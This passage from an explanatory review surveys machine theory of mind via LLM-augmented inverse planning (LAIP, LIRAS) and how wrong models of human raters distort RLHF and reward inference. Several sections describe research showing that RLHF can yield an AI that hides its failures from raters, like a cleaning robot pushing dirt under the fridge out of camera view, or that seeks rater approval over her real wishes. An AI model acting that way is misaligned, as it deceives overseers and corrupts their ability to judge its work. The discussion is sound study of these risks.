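*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* describes a system, LAIP, that uses the language model for more of the inference. The model generates possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each of them. The program then applies Bayes' rule. In one test, a person can see that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks on until she can see that the Japanese one is closed. She then goes back to the Chinese restaurant, although a Mexican one is also open. She evidently likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

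LAIP with GPT-4o gave this ordering, one of 20 possibilities, a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it would have had if all 20 were equally likely. LAIP lowered the probability to 0.3 per cent when the Japanese restaurant was open and she still turned back, so it took account of what she had found out on the way. Two other methods of prompting GPT-4o instead gave a higher probability to her preferring the Chinese food she ended up with.

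LAIP also allowed for circumstances better than the language model alone. In another test, a character called Alice likes Thai and Indian food but eats something else on three of four occasions because she is ill or has little choice. LAIP assigned a probability of 37 per cent to her real preferences, compared with 5 per cent for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food.

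In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), Ying, Truong and colleagues describe LIRAS, a system in which a vision-language model writes the problem down as a program. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is given the pictures and instructions that people saw and translates them into objects, rules and possible goals. An inverse-planning program then does the inference. The researchers tested LIRAS on the food-truck scenes from Baker and colleagues' 2017 study, on an astronaut crossing difficult terrain to collect packages, and on mazes with keys, doors and gems. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements.

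| What people judged | Gemini alone | Gemini writes the program and then answers itself | o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs about food trucks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Student's desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Value of packages to the astronaut | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Effort of each terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Goal in a maze, each key works once | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
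| Goal, keys can be reused | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Goal, keys open doors of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Goal, two players cooperating | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Reading the pictures was only part of Gemini's difficulty. It answered little better on most tasks when given the scene as a program, so most of LIRAS's gain over Gemini came from using the inverse-planning program to weigh the evidence. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better than Gemini without any such help, matching or slightly beating LIRAS on three of the eight judgements. Newer models have since overtaken o3.

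LIRAS adjusted to an unfamiliar rule better than the other models did. In one maze, a player walks towards a blue key. If each key works only once, people think she wants gem B. If keys are reusable, she could also use the blue key to open the two blue doors on the way to gem A, so people consider A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's estimates shifted in the same way, but the other models still rated B more likely.

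On the food trucks, LIRAS did worse than the model Baker and colleagues built by hand, whose correlation for desires was 0.91. Part of the difference may arise because Ying and colleagues also used the five scenes that Baker and colleagues had left out. LIRAS also needs worlds laid out as grids and an explicit list of permitted actions.

In both hybrids, the inverse-planning method shapes what the system assumes about people. LIRAS always uses the Boltzmann rule because its designers wrote that rule into it. The agreement between LIRAS's inferences and people's therefore supports the designers' theory of how people interpret actions, but does not show that Gemini had learned that theory. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, nobody supplied the assumption that people act rationally, so GPT-4o must have acquired it in training.

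### Agreement and accuracy

LAIP's results on one set of questions show how accuracy can differ from agreement. Each question asks what object a person in a flat is looking for, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | People | GPT-4 | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's belief is true | 85.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| Person's belief is false | 76.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Person has updated her belief | 65.0 | 2.7 | 80.4 |
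| Question concerns future actions | 68.3 | 42.7 | 64.3 |
| All | 74.0 | 34.0 | 67.5 |

LAIP's overall score is twice GPT-4's and fairly close to people's. But it scores 30 points below people when the person being observed has a false belief, and 15 points above them when she has updated her belief. Its lead in the second case comes from answers that differ from people's.

GPT-4o's orderings of candy and shock choices closely matched those of human observers. On the small animated worlds, LIRAS also agreed closely with people, and o3 did so less consistently. Researchers have compared models on the planning problems, the restaurants and the word game only with a correct answer, an ideal calculation or each other. LAIP's restaurant inferences had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Its developers did not collect human judgments for comparison, but they expect the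 inferences to match people's because those of similar models have done so before.

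## What happens to preference learning when the assumed psychology is wrong?

Training a language model on people's ratings depends on a theory of how people choose. Developers usually show a rater two answers to the same request and record which one she prefers. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so its answers score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

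To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational about the options they see:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values the rater places on the two options, and β is her reliability. Horter, Markham and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that developers typically use one fixed β for every comparison, which treats all mistakes as random noise. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but if most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

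### Dirt under the fridge

Suppose a rater compares two recordings of a cleaning robot. In recording A, the robot sweeps the dirt into the bin. In recording B, it finishes sooner by pushing the dirt under the fridge, where the camera can't see it. The rater values a clean floor at 3 and the longer wait in A at −1.

| | A: dirt in the bin | B: dirt under the fridge | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real worth to the rater | 2 | 0 | 2 |
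| Worth according to her beliefs | 2 | 3 | −1 |

With a β of 1, she prefers B in about 73 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to this figure assigns B a value 1 higher than A, when A is actually worth 2 more. If she had known about the dirt, she would have chosen A 88 per cent of the time. Adding more raters who watch through the same camera would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. A different positive β would change the size of the error but not its direction.

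Training then makes the error worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a trained system whose probability of giving an output is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(reward / λ)

where λ sets how strongly training holds the system to its earlier behaviour. If the robot used to do A and B equally often, a λ of 0.5 makes it push the dirt under the fridge 88 per cent of the time, and a λ of 0.2 makes it do so 99 per cent of the time. The rater herself preferred B only 73 per cent of the time.

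In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem in general. They model a rater as Boltzmann-rational about what she believes happened, and prove that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, puts extra effort into making a good impression, or both.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a theoretical study, proposes including the rater's beliefs in the model. If the developers know what the camera misses, they can correctly read her choice of B as a preference for clean floors and short waits. But her choices still don't show how much she minds dirt under the fridge, because she never knowingly sees any. Lang and colleagues prove that even when the learner correctly accounts for what raters can see, some ambiguity can remain no matter how much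 feedback the raters give.

### What raters expect of the agent

A rater who sees everything in a recording can still rate it wrongly if she misjudges what the agent would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along a cliff edge or take a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one.

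In a simplified version, an agent takes either a safe step, which leads to a reward of 0, or a risky one. After the risky step it can win 10 or lose 10, depending on what it does next. If it makes the losing move with probability p, the risky step is worth

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

The rater sees only the first step, before any reward arrives, so she would be indifferent if she judged only the recording. If she assumed perfect play afterwards, she would value the risky step at 10 and prefer it. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters instead use their own estimate of the agent's ability. A rater who thinks p is 0.1 values the risky step at 8 and recommends it. If p is really 0.7 after training, the step is worth −4, and an agent that follows her recommendation loses more often than it wins.

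To test whether such beliefs affect real raters, they led some people to expect a driving agent to be safe and others to expect it to be unsafe, then asked for their preferences about videos of driving. With 46 people in each group, the groups' preferences differed (p = .015), but the effect was small. A third group, which was not primed, did not differ reliably from either. The experiment shows that developers can shift preferences by changing what raters believe about an agent, but it is weaker evidence that raters' ordinary beliefs distort training much.

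In simulations, agents usually did best when the simulated rater's beliefs most closely matched what the agent could achieve after training. This suggests that developers should tell raters how capable the agent is likely to become, which is harder when nobody can predict its abilities.

### How much error can a learner tolerate?

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that it can. When actions can vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

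The person in their proof is very peculiar, however. She departs from the model only at the exact actions that the learner happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they prove a more hopeful result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with what they want:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The constant c measures how sharply the evidence points to one reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The result requires, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward changes, it does not become attractive again as the reward changes further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues admit that this condition fails even in some simple navigation problems.

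They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model came closer to how these people played. But the learner was programmed to assume that players wanted to land on the pad, and had to infer only where the pad was. The experiment therefore tested whether the learner could allow for players' mistakes, not whether it could discover what they were trying to do.

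Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in its model of human choice a learner can tolerate even with unlimited data. A learner that assumes people choose perfectly can tolerate none. One that assumes the Boltzmann model with the wrong positive β still ranks all courses of action correctly in the environment where it observed the person. If people follow some other rule, it still identifies the best course of action as long as they try every option sometimes and take the best one most often. For example, if a woman likes the red cup best and takes it 40 per cent of the time, and takes two others 30 per cent each, the learner will correctly identify her favourite, whatever process produced her choices. The rater who couldn't see under the fridge doesn't meet this condition, because she usually chose the worse option.

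The learner also has to know how people discount the future, meaning how much less a reward counts when it comes later. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all behaviour identically, to 1, for exact opposites. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same is true if the learner is wrong about how actions affect the world.

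The woman who received a bonus for entering the kitchen and paid it back with interest on leaving shows how this can happen. At a slightly different interest rate, the bonus and the repayment no longer cancel out, and if the bonus is large enough, the remainder can outweigh everything else she wants. Few people have rewards like this, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards from the start might help. But the designer then has to decide what people could plausibly want without excluding anything they do want.

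Their most general result is that arbitrarily small errors in observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward. With a β of 1, someone who values the red cup 0.02 more than the blue one takes it 50.5 per cent of the time. If her choices are wrongly recorded as 49.5 per cent red, the learner infers the opposite preference. This is a complete reversal on their scale, though she would hardly mind getting the other cup. The error matters more for someone who chooses so erratically that even her strong preferences barely affect her choices.

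Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure success, because two rewards can be very close numerically and still lead to opposite behaviour, as +0.01 and −0.01 do. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their bound is therefore good evidence that better models of people reduce the average error, but it does not guarantee that the learner will get the direction of a preference right.

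### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline and expects it to take two weeks. She misses the deadline because, as people often do, she underestimated the work. A learner that instead attributed her lateness to a preference for short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

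Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two weak assumptions. In one version, they first trained the learner on some tasks where what the person wanted was given. In the other, they started with a model of a rational planner, then adjusted that model and the reward estimate together.

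They tested both on simulated people moving around a grid, some rational and others short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways, with and without random errors. The first column of figures shows the reward an agent collected by acting on what the learner had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all twelve kinds of simulated person. The second shows how often the learner predicted a rational person's moves after the walls had changed.

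| Learner | Reward collected (%) | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes people are optimal | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assumes people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Starts from rationality, then learns planner and reward | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learns planner and reward from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The learner with no starting assumption predicted people's moves best but was almost useless for getting them what they wanted. It also best predicted the moves of short-sighted and overconfident people. The theorem would lead us to expect this result, which is unusually direct evidence that a system can become better at predicting people without learning their preferences.

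Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because the neural network that represented the planner was imprecise. A learner that assumed rationality and used an exact calculation instead of the network collected 98.1 per cent of the reward when the person was rational, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. But the same learner collected only about 9 per cent when the person was Boltzmann-rational, so an imprecise planner can lose much less reward than a wrong assumption.

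*Human irrationality* (2021) also found that a wrong assumption did more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a walker who can see only a few steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward because she never notices a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that the two rewards are worth about the same, while one that accounts for her short-sightedness avoids this mistake.

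### A richer theory of mistakes

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want to build a more structured theory of mind into the learner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner that assumes this can infer a person's goal from a failed plan and give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. Unlike a general preference for simple explanations, the assumption rules out the possibility that a person reliably works against her own aims.

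The theory is less helpful for errors that save no effort. A student who has underestimated how long the work would take before every deadline for ten years would need little time to remember the last one. A designer can add such errors one by one, but then the learner again depends on the list being complete.

Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the program sets

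β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With a k of 10 and a θ of 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02, so training almost ignores it.

The method was tested on puzzles that people often get wrong. In one, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Even when three-quarters of the training comparisons favoured the biased answer, models trained with the method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained the ordinary way, without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

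These comparisons were artificial, and the researchers could identify a better answer to every puzzle, which isn't possible for preferences. The method also can only give a suspect choice less weight. If it had flagged the rater's preference for the robot that hid the dirt, the reward model would have learned less from her mistake but nothing about what she would have chosen with a better view.

### Inferring values from other values

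Even a perfect theory of how people make mistakes would miss wishes they never have a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He argues that we can infer such values from other values, because people want many things for the sake of something else.

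His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference the person expects o to make to some other outcome x that she cares about. Suppose Miriam would give flu a value of −10, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. If she has no other reason to want it, the vaccine is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her. A learner that treated vaccination as a reward in itself would predict that she wants it even after she has become immune.

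The argument works only if people's values form a rational structure, which is plausible in the scorpion and flu examples. De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience suggesting that the brain computes expected values. But most of the confidence about Macron's cousin comes from assuming that he wants to stay healthy and has ordinary beliefs about scorpions. An observer who didn't share this assumption could not derive it from the formula. Miriam's vaccination is also ambiguous, since she might have no fear of flu and just need the certificate for work.

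The premise is weakest where values conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may have no settled view of how much freedom she would give up for security, and may construct a preference only when she has to choose. A learner could correctly infer that she values both and still have no basis for predicting her decision, because her values do not yet determine it. De Font-Reaulx's method is therefore more promising for recognising that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe than for predicting what they would sacrifice to prevent it.

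### Psychology absorbed from text

Designers might not need to write down this structure if language models have already learned it. Human writing is full of words such as "helpful", "honest" and "fair", and of arguments about when they apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that models may learn the approximate meanings of such words, meanings that a list of choices would reveal poorly. However, they think language models alone would model people poorly, and suggest using this knowledge inside a more structured theory of how people decide. De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistical learning can handle highly personal situations or unprecedented events. This objection is weaker against a model that has learned general reasons from text than against one that only matches people with similar tastes.

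Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested how models balance two of these values, honesty and kindness. For example, a friend might ask what you thought of her cake, which you would give one star out of five. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something like "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues used a psychological theory of polite speech to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to informing the listener, to making her feel good, and to appearing to care about each of these goals.

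Instructions to be informative or kind moved language models in the expected direction, but further than they moved people. The researchers also trained two open models on two sets of feedback with two methods. The starting model and the text it had learned from seemed to affect the final balance between being informative and being kind more than the choice of feedback or method did. This supports the view that models absorb values from text, but it also means developers may find it hard to correct a bad balance afterwards.

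Models can also absorb a wrong theory of people. GPT-4o, for example, overestimates how rationally people gamble. Models may learn from text how people describe and explain each other, and a learner that relies on such a model will inherit any errors in those descriptions.

### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main proposal is that satisfying preferences should not be an AI system's goal. They argue that preferences change, depend on context and are often incomplete, and that a single reward function hides the reasons behind them. They would instead have a system follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards.

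This approach would limit the damage from a wrong inference. Most people expect a good assistant to ask before doing anything drastic, and not to delete a student's paper because of a theory about what the student enjoys. The approach would also avoid having to reduce everything a person cares about to one score.

The proposal makes preference inference less dangerous, but the system would still have to understand people and infer what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating the goals of the person being helped. An assistant with excellent standards will still hand the woman the wrong cup if it misreads her reach. Developers would also have to learn the standards from what people say and do, and people make mistakes about standards too.

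### Inheriting human errors

A system that shared human intuitive psychology would also share its faults, such as the tendency to attribute behavior to character when circumstances explain it better. Suppose a man misses three appointments at a clinic because the only bus route there has closed. A receptionist may conclude that he doesn't care about his health. A booking system that reasoned the same way would infer that he places little value on the appointments and offer them to someone else, and it would do the same to every other patient who relied on that route.

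The natural reply is that a learner can represent a human error without making it. The learner in *Human irrationality* modelled the walker's short-sightedness without becoming short-sighted itself. Similarly, a booking system could use a model of how receptionists think to predict the complaint about the missed appointments, and use the bus timetable to infer what the patient wants. This is a good reply when the relevant circumstances are on record.

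It is less convincing where the error is hard to detect. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that language models pick up human biases both from text and from later training, so a model that checks for biases may share them. In one of their two experiments, the checking model was systematically wrong about some biases. The researchers corrected it using 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing the model's judgments where necessary. To do the same for missed appointments, someone would first have to reliably label which absences reflected a patient's wishes.

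### Understanding without helping

A system could infer exactly what someone wants and do nothing about it, or use it against them, as confidence tricksters do. De Font-Reaulx assumes that the AI aims to maximise the values it infers, which is reasonable in a paper about inference but leaves out a large part of the problem. In Lang and colleagues' setting, a better understanding of the rater could even do harm, because a robot that could infer what she sees could hide the dirt out of her view.

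One reply is that some systems are designed to act on the reward they infer. In inverse reinforcement learning, an engineer can pass the learner's estimate of the reward to a planner, which searches for actions that score well on it. If the estimate is right and the planner works, the system will do what the person wants, so a more accurate estimate makes the system more helpful.

That connection is much looser in a language model. Its knowledge of people comes mostly from predicting text, while RLHF rewards it for answers that the reward model scores highly. A model could use that knowledge to serve a rater's wishes or to win her approval, and where she can't tell the difference, her ratings will not favour the first over the second. Testing whether a model can infer someone's intentions does not show which of these it will do, so researchers have to test that separately, in situations where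 the helpful action differs from the one that would please the rater.
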